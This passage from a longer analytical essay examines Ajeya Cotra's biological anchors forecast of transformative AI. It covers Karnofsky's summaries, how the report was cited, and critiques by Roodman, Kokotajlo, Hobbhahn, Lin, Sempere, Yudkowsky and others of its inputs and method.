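Karnofsky also compared AI models with animal brains. Before 2020, large models were about the size of a honeybee's brain. GPT-3 was close to the size of a mouse's brain, but less than 1 per cent of the size of a human's. He suggested that models might soon do anything a person can do with about a second of thought, and that GPT-3 already wrote rather like someone who gave each word no more than a second. Lay readers could try GPT-3 and judge this for themselves, but they could hardly do the same with most of Cotra's inputs.

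When Karnofsky simplified the report, he also changed its definition of TAI. Cotra had defined TAI by a tenfold rise in economic growth, while Karnofsky defined it as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". He focused on systems that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Such systems might well produce Cotra's tenfold rise, but perhaps only after some delay. Readers of the two accounts could therefore have taken the same forecast date to refer to different events.

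Karnofsky acknowledged that the method required many assumptions and uncertain estimates, which made it less reliable. He trusted it less than models of the spread of COVID-19, which were simpler, and pointed out that it had little history, whereas many experts had worked on climate models for decades.

Based on the arguments, he also thought the report was more likely to put TAI too late than too early. He found it hard to rule out that someone would find a method that needed much less compute than brute-force training, and he thought Cotra had been too cautious about how long the training tasks would need to be. But he preferred to be conservative about such a large claim, so his own best guess for the date stayed close to hers.

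Karnofsky had weighed the arguments and found that they pointed to an earlier date than Cotra's, but he chose to stay with her estimate. His published figure was therefore not a second forecast that independently agreed with hers.

The reported median varied slightly from source to source. Karnofsky's summary put it at 2055, and a reader who questioned Cotra in early 2021 quoted her as giving the same year. Cotra told Filan it was 2053, and Epoch AI's visual guide put it at 2052. These differences are trivial compared with the model's range, but a reader who saw only the median would not have known how wide that range was.

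The Epoch AI guide came out in June 2022. Its author had heard that people were already using the report's results in AI governance work, and thought the report had probably had a major influence on many safety researchers' views. The author also suspected that few people had read the report in full because it was so long. These were impressions, and the guide gave no examples of the governance work. It is plausible that the report was both influential and rarely read in full, since summaries were much easier to read. Summaries were also less reliable, and a reader who relied on the guide would have had no way to notice that it had swapped two weights.

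### Why people argued in Cotra's terms

In a comment beneath *Draft report on AI timelines*, Kokotajlo called it the best thing anyone had written on the subject, although his own median was about eighteen years earlier than the report's. When people asked for his views, he first asked whether they had read it. If they had, he explained why he thought TAI would need less computation than Ajeya Cotra estimated and why the requirement might fall faster than she projected. If they had not, he explained her framework and why all discussion of timelines should begin with it. He wrote to Cotra that he usually described his timelines as "like Ajeya's, except...".

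He likened her model to the models climate scientists use, and other methods to extending a line through past temperatures. He objected to averaging a date from her report with one from another method, such as extrapolating trends in economic growth. He thought everyone should start from her model and adjust it for whatever it left out. For example, someone who thought data would hold AI back more than computing power could raise the estimate of what training required, then replace the trend in algorithmic progress with a forecast of how quickly developers would gather data.

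Kokotajlo believed that the model made few or no assumptions, but Cotra told Filan that the analysis would be of no use to people who rejected its basic premise. This premise was that some amount of computation within her very wide range would let researchers train a transformative model within a few years. Someone who gave this only a 10 per cent chance could never get more than a 10 per cent probability of TAI this century, whatever they believed about prices or budgets. They could still fill in the spreadsheet, as Kokotajlo said, but the result would mostly reflect their initial doubt.

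People who did accept the foundation could use the model to find exactly where they disagreed. Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, released a version that treated a scaled-up GPT-3 as a separate hypothesis. With Cotra's other assumptions unchanged, the median moved to 2040. Two people whose dates were ten years apart could discover that they differed mainly over whether a larger language model would be enough. Cotra thought the field was still too young to settle its larger questions, and that breaking them into smaller ones was the main kind of progress it could make.

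Cotra told Filan that before the report, some people thought AGI could come any day because computers as powerful as the brain were already cheap. Others thought that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could not produce AGI and that it might be seventy years away. By estimating how much computation training would require, Cotra gave a reason to expect something in between. People in either group could then explain which part of her calculation they would change.

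Kokotajlo used Cotra's model as his reference point because he had examined it, and he rejected several of her numbers, so not every mention of the report should be read as deference. But if everyone followed his advice and derived their timelines from the same model, their agreement would be weaker evidence, because a mistake in the model's structure would affect them all.

### What else people could have cited

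Cotra named three other approaches that she found helpful, one of which was to ask experts. The best survey she knew of, by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2017, covered a few hundred researchers with papers at a leading machine learning conference. As Cotra remembered it, the answers implied a 50 per cent chance of AI that powerful by 2050 or 2060, broadly in line with her own model. But small changes in the wording of the questions had altered the answers a good deal, and she doubted that the respondents had thought hard about them.

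Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the chance of building AGI without using detailed knowledge of AI. Cotra explained his approach by imagining someone who hid in a cave in 1950, when AI research was beginning, and later learned only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had yet built AGI.

David Roodman, also writing for Open Philanthropy, projected the world economy's future growth from its growth over the past several thousand years. He found that the growth rate had tended to rise over that period, though not in the last hundred years. Cotra treated his work and Davidson's as checks on her own. They would have worried her if they had implied very different dates, but she did not think either could replace an estimate based on computing power.

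The survey was the only one of the three from outside Open Philanthropy, so Open Philanthropy staff had produced most of the careful estimates that a reader in 2021 could have compared with Cotra's. They used quite different methods, so their agreement was still some evidence for their conclusions, but they shared an employer and some advisers.

In early 2021 a questioner at Ajeya Cotra's forum session noted that the median forecast for "fully general AI" was 2035 on Metaculus, a website where members of the public submit forecasts. That was fifteen or twenty years earlier than Cotra's forecast, but the Metaculus question was about a much easier target, a single system that could pass a version of the Turing test, score well on a test of common-sense language understanding, reach the 75th percentile on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Cotra thought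 2035 was reasonable for that target and said her own best guess might be even sooner.

### Citing the report and planning around it

A writer can cite the report as something worth reading, use one of its numbers in an estimate, or make a plan that would have to change if the number were wrong. The report's accuracy matters much less if people only cite it, and a link is evidence only that someone cited it.

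Organisations with different sources of funding linked to the report. The FTX Future Fund did so in September 2022, when it announced a prize for work on its beliefs about AI. Its money came from the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, so it probably didn't link to the report to please Open Philanthropy. Annual reviews that compared AI safety charities for donors linked to the report in December 2020 and December 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* listed it, alongside Carlsmith's and Davidson's, as one of three public reports on the likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. The foundation presented Cotra's report as an achievement, but still called it a draft and did not adopt 2050 as its official date.

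Karnofsky used the report's estimate directly, setting his own best guess close to it. Cotra told Filan that several of her friends had put more of their money into AI and hardware companies, though she did not say that her report was the reason. She had not changed any of her own personal decisions.

One project grew out of the report. After finishing it, Cotra and her colleagues began working with a grantee who was gathering data on algorithmic progress. He identified important computing problems, such as searching or sorting, and traced how the best methods had improved since about 1950. If the number of steps needed to handle N items falls from N³ to N² log N, for example, a thousand items take about ten million steps instead of a billion. For some problems, mathematicians have also proved a minimum number of steps, so he could see how much room for improvement remained. The project depended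 much more on Cotra's framework than on her estimated date for TAI, because better data would be useful whether TAI was due in 2035 or 2070.

When Filan asked how a listener could get into this kind of research, Cotra suggested trying to settle one of the report's open questions, such as the future of computer hardware. She said good work on these questions would be useful and would also get the person noticed. The advice was sensible, but it gave people who wanted a career in the field a practical reason to work within her framework, whether or not they found it convincing.

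For Open Philanthropy, the median mattered less than the chance of TAI arriving soon. Cotra told Filan that the foundation mainly wanted to know whether there was a convincing case for a substantial chance within ten or twenty years. If so, it would put more money into AI relative to other causes. It could also make its work more specific, because it would have a fair chance of knowing which institutions would build TAI and what kind of model they would use.

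If she had found no plausible way for TAI to arrive within thirty years, the foundation would have moved toward work that takes longer to have an effect. She mentioned programmes for high school students, efforts to influence political parties, and broad education in rationality and effective altruism. The foundation would then have tried to reach people whose children might become AI researchers, and would have asked much less of anyone studying machine learning in 2021.

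Cotra's own probability of TAI by 2036 was only slightly above the 10 per cent that Karnofsky had used in 2016, and she said the foundation had been betting on a similar timeline before she wrote the report. Her finding therefore supported its existing policy. That policy might not have changed if her median had been 2060 instead of 2050, provided the chance by 2036 stayed the same. Forum readers mostly discussed the median, which mattered much less to the foundation's basic choice.

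By 2021 Cotra was looking for technical safety projects that she would want hundreds of people to work on. When Filan asked whether the report had helped, she said writing it had taught her a lot about machine learning and introduced her to researchers, both of which had been very useful. But she could not trace any specific project idea back to the probability of TAI in a given period.

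## Critics who kept the model and changed its inputs

A few readers replaced numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet and published the results, while others argued about one anchor or how she had combined all six. Most accepted her main idea that TAI would arrive around the time developers could afford to train it, but their changes put the median anywhere from about 2030 to after 2100.

### Averaging anchors that contradict one another

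David Roodman, who had projected long-run economic growth for Open Philanthropy, reviewed an early draft in April 2020, five months before Cotra released the report. His review was added to a folder of public reviews more than two years later, so early readers outside the foundation did not have it.

Roodman objected to averaging the anchors' distributions, because the anchors contradict one another. For example, one anchor might put the requirement at around 10³⁰ FLOP and another at around 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of two powers of ten, so that about two thirds of its probability lies within a factor of 100 of its centre. Averaging them with equal weight gives a distribution with two humps. It assigns a 25 per cent chance that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough, but only a 14 per cent chance that the requirement lies between 10³² and 10³⁴, midway between the two centres.

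Roodman views the anchors as, in principle, uncertain measurements of the same quantity. The standard way to combine such measurements is to multiply the two distributions at each point and rescale the result to add up to one. In the example, this gives a single hump centred on 10³³, with a 52 per cent chance of a requirement between 10³² and 10³⁴. The chance that 10³⁰ is enough falls below 2 per cent. Neither anchor's distribution peaks at 10³³, but it becomes the most likely value because it is the least implausible one if both anchors are informative.

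Roodman wanted Cotra to ask what could reconcile the anchors rather than apply this rule mechanically, and he came to favour a single framework with two levels of training. At the lower level, a developer trains one network, much as an animal learns while growing up. At the upper level, the developer tries different designs, much as evolution did, and each design needs its own training run. If one run took 10²⁷ FLOP and the search took a million runs, the total would be 10³³ FLOP. The framework would narrow the forecast but could move the date earlier or later.

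Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed with Roodman. They replied that Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first TAI will look like, and that a short horizon and a long horizon can't both describe it. In their view, multiplying them makes no sense because the result can favor a horizon in between that is unlikely under either hypothesis.

This reply seems right for the three neural network anchors but is less convincing for the lifetime and evolution anchors, which Roodman's two levels would join into one account. Another commenter suggested that any of several routes might lead to TAI, in which case only the earliest matters. If the two anchors in the example were independent routes, the chance that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough would be about 50 per cent. The same two anchors can therefore give 2, 25 or 50 per cent, depending on how they are related.

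### Shorter timelines from the same spreadsheet

Kokotajlo, who worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2021, went through Cotra's spreadsheet and changed each input he disagreed with. Years later he recalled getting a median of about 2030, close to the 2032 he had given in early 2021.

He thought that training transformative AI with 2020 methods would take much less computation than Cotra estimated, and that this requirement might fall faster than she expected. To support the first point, he asked in 2021 what researchers could build with existing methods and a trillion times the computation used for GPT-3. He described several possible projects, including a much larger game-playing agent, and argued that at least one would probably succeed. He also wanted to forecast a different event, the point of no return after which people could do little to reduce the risk from AI.

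Getting a median near 2030 from the model requires a large change to its inputs. Under Cotra's own trends, the medium horizon anchor would still need about 150,000 times more computation in 2030 than anyone could afford. Closing that gap through the requirement alone would mean lowering the anchor's 2020 median from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which lies between the lifetime and short horizon anchors. If the requirement halved every year instead of every two years, lowering the median to about 6 × 10³⁰ would be enough. Someone who gets 2030 from the spreadsheet must therefore believe that TAI needs far less computation than Cotra's middle anchors imply, or that at least one of the trends is much faster.

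Yudkowsky later suggested that people with this much freedom to choose inputs pick a date first and then look for inputs that produce it. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that intuition was still central.

Marius Hobbhahn, who had studied hardware trends with Epoch AI, published a full alternative set of inputs in November 2022. He had meant it for the FTX Future Fund's prize, but the fund collapsed that month. He wrote that he had listed his disagreements before running the model, and would have argued for longer timelines if those disagreements had implied them. He thought his disagreements also applied to the shorter timelines Cotra had published that August.

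Hobbhahn's largest change was to the size of the network. Cotra had allowed for ten times the brain's computation, but Hobbhahn thought the brain might be larger than a machine would need. A person learns from little data and can't split the learning between many copies, so the brain may have evolved to be bigger to compensate. He acknowledged the counterargument that the brain's limited energy supply may already have made it very efficient.

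He also thought Cotra had underestimated algorithmic progress. Language models seemed to be improving faster than the image classifiers she had relied on, and her estimate left out gains from better compilers, programming libraries and specialised chips, and from AI systems speeding up AI research. He nearly removed the genome anchor because he saw no plausible way to translate bytes of DNA into network parameters. He reduced the evolution anchor's weight because gradient descent, the usual training method, is much more efficient than evolution and developers can build human knowledge into a network. Only one of his changes, a slower fall in the price of computation, lengthened timelines.

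| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's computation relative to the brain's | 10 times | about 0.3 times | 0.1 times |
| Halving time of the requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Weight on lifetime and short horizon anchors | 25% | 34% | 56% |
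| Weight on genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |
| Year when the probability reaches 75% | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 |

Shrinking the network reduces the training requirement more than proportionally, because in Cotra's model a network that does less work per second also has fewer parameters and needs less feedback. Going from 10 times the brain's computation to 0.3 times divides the work per second by about 32 and the training requirement by about 500. In the simple calculation for the medium horizon anchor, this change alone moves the date from 2045 to 2036. Adding Hobbhahn's other two rates moves it only to about 2034. His faster algorithmic progress by itself would leave the date at 2045 because of Cotra's floor.

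Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident even with his own inputs, because it used a single rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor and a single rate of change for the price of computation. If there is no floor and the medium horizon anchor's halving time could equally well be one, two or four years, its median could become affordable in 2037, 2043 or 2049. If the price of computation might also halve every two years or every three and a half, the range widens to between 2036 and 2052. Cotra's forecast already covered many decades because she was very unsure of the 2020 requirement. Fixed rates therefore matter most for the early and late dates, where errors in several trends can add up.

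Hobbhahn's independent impression had a median of 2041. He made its spread wider than that of his version of the model to allow for wars, pandemics and other disruptions. In December 2023, after more conversations and thought, he wrote that his median for AGI was now 2030 or earlier and that he had probably been wrong about hardware slowing down. He was less sure about TAI, because he had conflicting beliefs about how powerful AI would affect the economy.

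### A design the anchors may leave out

Not all critics argued for earlier dates. In April 2022 Jennifer Lin wrote *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, which later won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. She doubted that the network designs of the time would lead to AGI, even with enormous amounts of computation.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) collected Lin's arguments with those of other critics. Lin pointed out that signals in the brain run backward as well as forward, through a network much more complicated than the artificial ones of 2020. The brain's structure also changes during an animal's life, while developers normally fix an artificial network's design before training it. If intelligence depends on features like these, making existing networks larger may never produce it.

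Cotra's evolution anchor seems to offer a way around this, since researchers could search for the right design as evolution did, but Lin replied that nobody knows how to specify the set of designs to search. The set must be broad enough to include the right design but narrow enough for researchers to find it. She suggested estimating the size of the set and then how much computation it would take to search it, if necessary by trying every design.

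One reader compared Lin's and Cotra's probabilities that the brain has some such missing ingredient, which were about 50 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. The reader thought even 5 per cent was generous given the history of AI. Lin agreed with this description of the dispute. She thought uncertainty about this number might dominate discussions of timelines, and hoped people would work more on estimating it.

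Her number sharply lowers Cotra's probabilities. If there is a 50 per cent chance that TAI needs a design nobody finds this century, the anchors share the other 50 per cent. Cotra's probability of TAI by 2050 then falls from 47 to about 25 per cent, and it reaches only about 40 per cent by 2100, so the median lies beyond this century. This assumption may be stronger than Lin's own view, since she could imagine the breakthroughs taking well over thirty years but did not rule them out before 2100. With the reader's 5 per cent, the forecast would hardly differ from Cotra's. None of the three had a measurement that could settle this, and Lin called her own arguments preliminary.

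### What it would cost to rerun evolution

In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022), Nuño Sempere, then a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, also argued for somewhat later dates. Cotra had counted only the computation done by nervous systems, about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Sempere replied that anyone rerunning evolution would also have to simulate the world that neurons respond to. A program learning the board game Go, for example, needs a board as well as a network.

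Cotra had considered this in the report. For a model that works with text, images or video, the environment takes almost no computation to run. Game-playing programs used roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and she expected the model's share to grow. But she was not confident that this would hold in a rich simulated world, and she did not include the environment's computation in her formula.

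A commenter on Sempere's post tried to estimate how detailed a simulated environment could be if it got 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, little enough to leave Cotra's total almost unchanged. That is about 10¹² FLOP per second for each 10-metre by 10-metre square of the Earth's surface, comparable to a high-end graphics card. This might be enough for a detailed physical world, but if every nematode needed its own graphics card, the computation required would rise by about seven orders of magnitude. Another reader noted that Cotra's rates of algorithmic progress came from training neural networks, and that the computation needed to simulate a world might fall more slowly.

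Other estimates of how much computation evolution required vary enormously. In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blogger called meanderingmoose argued that natural selection acts on whole organisms in their surroundings, with no special place for neurons, and counted atoms instead. Ahuja and Schmidt noticed that the blogger's inputs multiply to 10⁶⁰, not the published 10⁷⁰. Ege Erdil estimated 10⁴⁵ from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and the least energy that computation can use, with rough allowances for waste. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced this theoretical minimum with the energy the human body uses, and proposed an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's estimate.

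They had first hoped to develop Sempere's objection and spent about fifteen hours looking for the simplest world that might produce intelligence. They gave up partly because the project undermined the appeal of the evolution anchor, which is that evolution did produce human intelligence. A smaller, simpler world is only a guess about what might work.

None of this changes Cotra's median much, because the evolution anchor has only 10 per cent of the weight. About half of the anchor's distribution becomes affordable by 2100, so removing it entirely would take roughly five percentage points off the 78 per cent chance of TAI by then. Sempere recommended only a small change for most readers. He cared about the anchor because it gave even sceptics a reason to expect AGI this century, since researchers could repeat what evolution did if all else failed. The commenter who made the graphics card calculation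 had not realised that anyone relied on the anchor so heavily. Another commenter pointed out that Karnofsky had emphasised it as an upper bound.

### Whom the critics were writing for

These critics examined Cotra's inputs closely and got different dates from the same framework. Kokotajlo got about 2030 and Hobbhahn 2036, compared with Cotra's 2052. Roodman's review also shows that Cotra faced serious criticism from a colleague before she released the draft.

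Some of the critics expected the biological anchors report to influence their readers' timelines. Hobbhahn called it the canonical model and addressed people whose timelines it already influenced. Ahuja and Schmidt recommended their work to anyone who might "defer to the report" to determine their AI timelines.

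## Critics who rejected the method, and the reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that no change to Cotra's inputs could fix the forecast. In December 2021, he argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) that estimates of the brain's computing power are almost no help in predicting when AGI will arrive. He wrote the essay as an imaginary debate with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, so he invented Open Philanthropy's lines.

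Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI, which Open Philanthropy listed among its AI grantees in 2019. *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky* (2014) shows that he had also known people at the foundation for years. Muehlhauser read a draft of the 2021 essay and thought Yudkowsky should admit to a failed forecast of his own, and Yudkowsky included one. In 1999, as a teenager, he had called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself beyond human control. Open Philanthropy's funding of MIRI evidently did not stop him from attacking the foundation's forecast in public, though a researcher applying for a first grant might have felt less free to do so.

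### What went wrong in 1988

Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations per second, working from the retina, the part whose computation scientists understood best. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. They reached it in 2008, but AGI did not follow.

Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at a given level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of available computing power and almost no information about the other two. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a joke law, under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were true, nobody could work out when the world would end without knowing the IQ needed today.

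Cotra objected that such forecasts leave out training. Yudkowsky replied that this was obvious only in hindsight. In 1988 chess programs searched through possible moves and needed little training, and researchers could not get networks of more than about three layers to work. As late as 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 statistical models, because nobody had a good way to put that much computation into a single model. Moravec could not have known that training would become so important, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to think Cotra could know what would be important in 2040.

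Yudkowsky also compared computation with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know brains and chips use energy very differently. He thought they would use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seemed more sensible only because nobody knew how either would turn it into intelligence.

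Karnofsky answered on 23 December in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky 2021). He said a forecast based on power consumption would interest him if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's consumption, and was now within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thought the relationship between AI's abilities and computation had roughly followed this pattern. This is reasonable, since a pattern can be useful for forecasting before anyone understands its cause. But in 2021 the largest language models were still closer in size to a mouse's brain than a human's, so the forecast depended on the pattern continuing well beyond the evidence.

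### Methods nobody had invented yet

Cotra had allowed for algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky did not think a steady rate could represent it. He expected researchers to find a different route to AGI rather than a way to use less compute to train the brain-sized network she described.

Yudkowsky tested Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress against the past. If methods halve the computation required every two to three years, they became about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. A researcher limited to the methods of 2006 should then be able to match any AI system of 2021 by using fifty times as much computing power. Yudkowsky thought this was plainly false, because the networks of 2006 did not keep improving when researchers made them deeper.

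Paul Christiano replied with figures from computer chess, which the blogger Scott Alexander quoted in *Biological Anchors* (Alexander 2022). Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. Modern software could have won that tournament with about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the computation more than a thousandfold, so hardware seems to have contributed far more. But when Christiano used the 2015 level of play as the target instead, software mattered much more, because the old programs could not reach that level with any amount of computation.

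This exchange only partly answers Yudkowsky's objection. Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on the falling amount of compute needed to match AlexNet, a level of performance researchers had already reached. Nobody had reached transformative AI (TAI), so her case was closer to trying to make the programs of 1995 play as well as those of 2015.

Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on computation in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Alexander describes him as an independent researcher with links to Open Philanthropy and MIRI. Shulman noted that the computation used in AI had grown by many powers of ten, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. More computation lets researchers run more experiments and gives them reason to look for methods that can use it. On this view, new methods tend to appear once computers are powerful enough for them, so a forecast based mainly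 on computation can be useful even if the methods change.

### Why the error might run late

Yudkowsky also thought 2050 was too late, but as the imaginary Open Philanthropy in his essay points out, this does not follow from his claim that the method is uninformative. If Cotra's route to AGI would work, someone might sooner find another that needs less computation, and her date would be too late. If it would not work, AGI might need more computation than she estimated, and her date could be too early.

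Yudkowsky accepted some of this and separated the two claims. He wrote that people would learn very little about the date from the biological estimate, and that his own view of AI independently led him to expect an earlier one. He reasoned that knowledge accumulates, researchers look for the cheapest and quickest route, and thirty years is long enough to find several new routes.

He put the same argument in Cotra's terms, although he thought this would only get a slightly better answer from a bad method. He supposed that AGI would require an amount of computation somewhere between all that done by evolution and that done by one brain. Gradient descent had already lowered the requirement to about ten orders of magnitude below evolution's total, and new discoveries would presumably lower it further. He declined to estimate a year from this. He acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median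 well before 2050, but advised people to plan for no more than two years' warning.

The history of forecasting only weakly supports his view of the direction of error. As Alexander noted, Moravec had expected AI too soon. The next unforeseen change could also make AGI more expensive, as large training runs had done.

Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that forecasters always put AI about thirty years away. Cotra's estimate of 2052 was 32 years away when she released her draft. In a comment on Karnofsky's reply, Matthew Barnett fitted a trend line to a set of past forecasts he had plotted, and it did not match the law well. The match looked better after he left out predictions for dates after 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary, and the median forecast was then 25 years away. Karnofsky pointed out that his own median was forty years away,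 while other readers of the report had arrived at fifteen or less. The closeness of Cotra's estimate to thirty years is a reason to check how she chose her inputs, but it does not show that any of them is wrong.

### The report as a bound

Karnofsky replied mainly that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the report's purpose. Cotra had estimated when developers could afford to build TAI by training one enormous network, without claiming that they would build it that way. By then, someone might have used that method or a cheaper one.

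Karnofsky had made the same case to sceptics in general in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Karnofsky 2021). He agreed that developers would almost certainly not build TAI the way the model implies, that computation was probably not the only major obstacle, and that Cotra had left out factors almost certain to be significant. He still thought the report showed which probabilities were hard to defend.

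| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33–90% |

If Cotra's projected trends held, developers could afford by 2060 to train a network ten times the size of the brain, even on tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt once. They would also have had forty years to improve their methods and collect data. Karnofsky said he would be "mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by then. On most subjects he would take that to mean a probability of 60 to 65 per cent, but he lowered it to 50 because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof.

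In his essay, Yudkowsky had anticipated the upper-bound argument and answered that Cotra's route might not work at all, in which case the year when it becomes affordable would not be an upper bound. He suspected that a GPT network scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps around the level people might expect of GPT-4. Karnofsky did not expect the exact GPT design to produce TAI either, but he thought something fairly similar had a good chance, given enormous computing power and decades of further work. Yudkowsky had called the assumption that Cotra's route would work "probably false", while Karnofsky considered a slightly modified version "tentative and probably true".

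This disagreement is much like the one over Lin's missing ingredient, and just as hard to settle. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky on this point cannot use the report even as a bound. However, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander 2026) reported that by February 2026 the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared and larger models had mostly continued to improve predictably.

### A bound that comes too late

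Even if Karnofsky was right that the bound holds, the date it gives may still be too late to be of much use. An upper bound limits how late TAI will arrive but does not show how much sooner it might come. A person who gives TAI a 5 per cent chance by 2060 should raise that figure after reading the report, but a person who expects TAI in 2032 will find nothing in it that conflicts with that view.

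Karnofsky conceded that if someone expected TAI soon for reasons unrelated to the brain, the report gave them no argument for changing their mind. He argued against such short timelines on the grounds that he had seen no strong arguments for them and that the burden of proof lay with those who held them.

This makes the upper limit of his range for 2036 harder to defend than the lower limit. Cotra's model supports the lower limit of 10 per cent by showing ways TAI could be affordable by then. It supports the upper limit of 50 per cent only if training needs a long horizon or computation is the main constraint on TAI. Yudkowsky doubted both, so in his view little besides the burden of proof supported the upper limit.

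Cotra had considered treating her probabilities as too low, because she had not modelled some cheaper routes to TAI, but decided that other obstacles might cancel this out. She recommended reading them as "a rough central estimate", so readers who quoted 2050 as a best guess had understood her correctly. Karnofsky's defence therefore supports a more modest claim than the one most people were repeating. A foundation deciding how much money to hold back would learn from his version that it should not plan for TAI in 2150, but it would need other evidence to choose between preparing for 2032 and preparing for 2050.

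One commenter beneath the reply argued that the burden of proof shifts when people decide what to do, because wrongly expecting an early date still leaves the world better prepared, while wrongly expecting a late one may leave too little time. Karnofsky, who appears to have written the answer, agreed. He said he often acted as though TAI were ten to fifteen years away, partly because he could have the most influence if it arrived around then. His median forecast was around 2060, some twenty-five years later than this working assumption.

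### The demand to move toward 2050

Yudkowsky also criticised people who used the report to correct others. He invented a character called Humbali, who insists that anyone less than certain of their own timelines should move them toward Open Philanthropy's. Yudkowsky wrote that he had recently met an effective altruist who was puzzled, even offended, that he had not moved his. He said that Open Philanthropy itself did not argue this way.

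Humbali reasons that a forecast spread over more years is less confident, so anyone who admits they might be wrong should make their forecast later and wider. Yudkowsky asks him to consider a median of 50,000 years from now. That forecast is spread over far more years than Cotra's but gives AGI only about a 1 per cent chance of arriving within the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident. Doubt about one's own forecast is therefore not in itself a reason to move it later.

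Moving toward Cotra's date because she might know better can be sensible, but it is deference and requires some reason to think her method works. One offended acquaintance is too little evidence to judge how common Humbali's attitude was, though Karnofsky's concession is a direct answer to Humbali.

Yudkowsky thought that the report's many caveats and alternative calculations would make readers trust it more, when they should have led Cotra to discard the model. A participant in the discussion around *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) took the milder view that the estimate was somewhat useful in private to people who understood its limits, but that publishing a number with so many caveats was a mistake. This participant had faced a similar choice in 2015 while estimating the market for carbon fibre in cars, and in more than one such case had decided not to publish a figure.

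### How much depends on cheaper chips

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption about Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which has made computing steadily cheaper. If computing keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually be able to afford almost any method, even rerunning evolution. Alexander, who summarised the critique, replied that the model is still useful because it calculates when that would happen.

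The simple calculation for the medium horizon anchor shows how much this assumption matters. On Cotra's trends, a training run of the median size becomes affordable in 2045. If computing stopped getting cheaper after 2025 but her other trends continued, the run would still cost more than ten times the largest available budget in 2100. If computing kept getting cheaper but methods had stopped improving in 2020, the run would become affordable in the mid-2060s.

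Nostalgebraist was therefore right that the result depends heavily on Moore's law, but much of that dependence comes from the limits Cotra placed on algorithmic progress. Without them, the median compute requirement becomes affordable around 2053 even if computing gets no cheaper after 2025. Cotra chose these limits with almost no evidence, which supports nostalgebraist's other complaint, that she spent her time on the wrong parts of the model. Nostalgebraist did praise her for admitting how little time she had spent on algorithmic progress.

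Moore's law may also not hold for as long as the calculation needs. A commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* noted that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes around 25 years to double. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC opened a $17 billion factory in 2020. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost 1 per cent of the world's annual output by the late 2040s and all of it by about 2080. Cotra expected Moore's law to end, but at full speed it would not reach her limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar until the late 2070s.

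### A spaceship as big as the Moon

Alexander's essay of February 2022 begins its criticism with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and decides that a ship as big as the Moon could too. The largest ship in 1858 is about 200 metres long, and ships double in length every eighteen years. Using a rough figure of 350 kilometres for the Moon's width, the scientist arrives at 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. (Alexander admitted adjusting the numbers to get this result, and the real Moon is about ten times wider.) The scientist has measured something that grows steadily but doesn't know how rockets work.

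Alexander did not think the ship analogy settled the matter, because enough computation can make up for some ignorance about how to build a mind, whereas a bigger ship gets no closer to space. For example, a program with unlimited computing power could play Go perfectly by checking every possible game.

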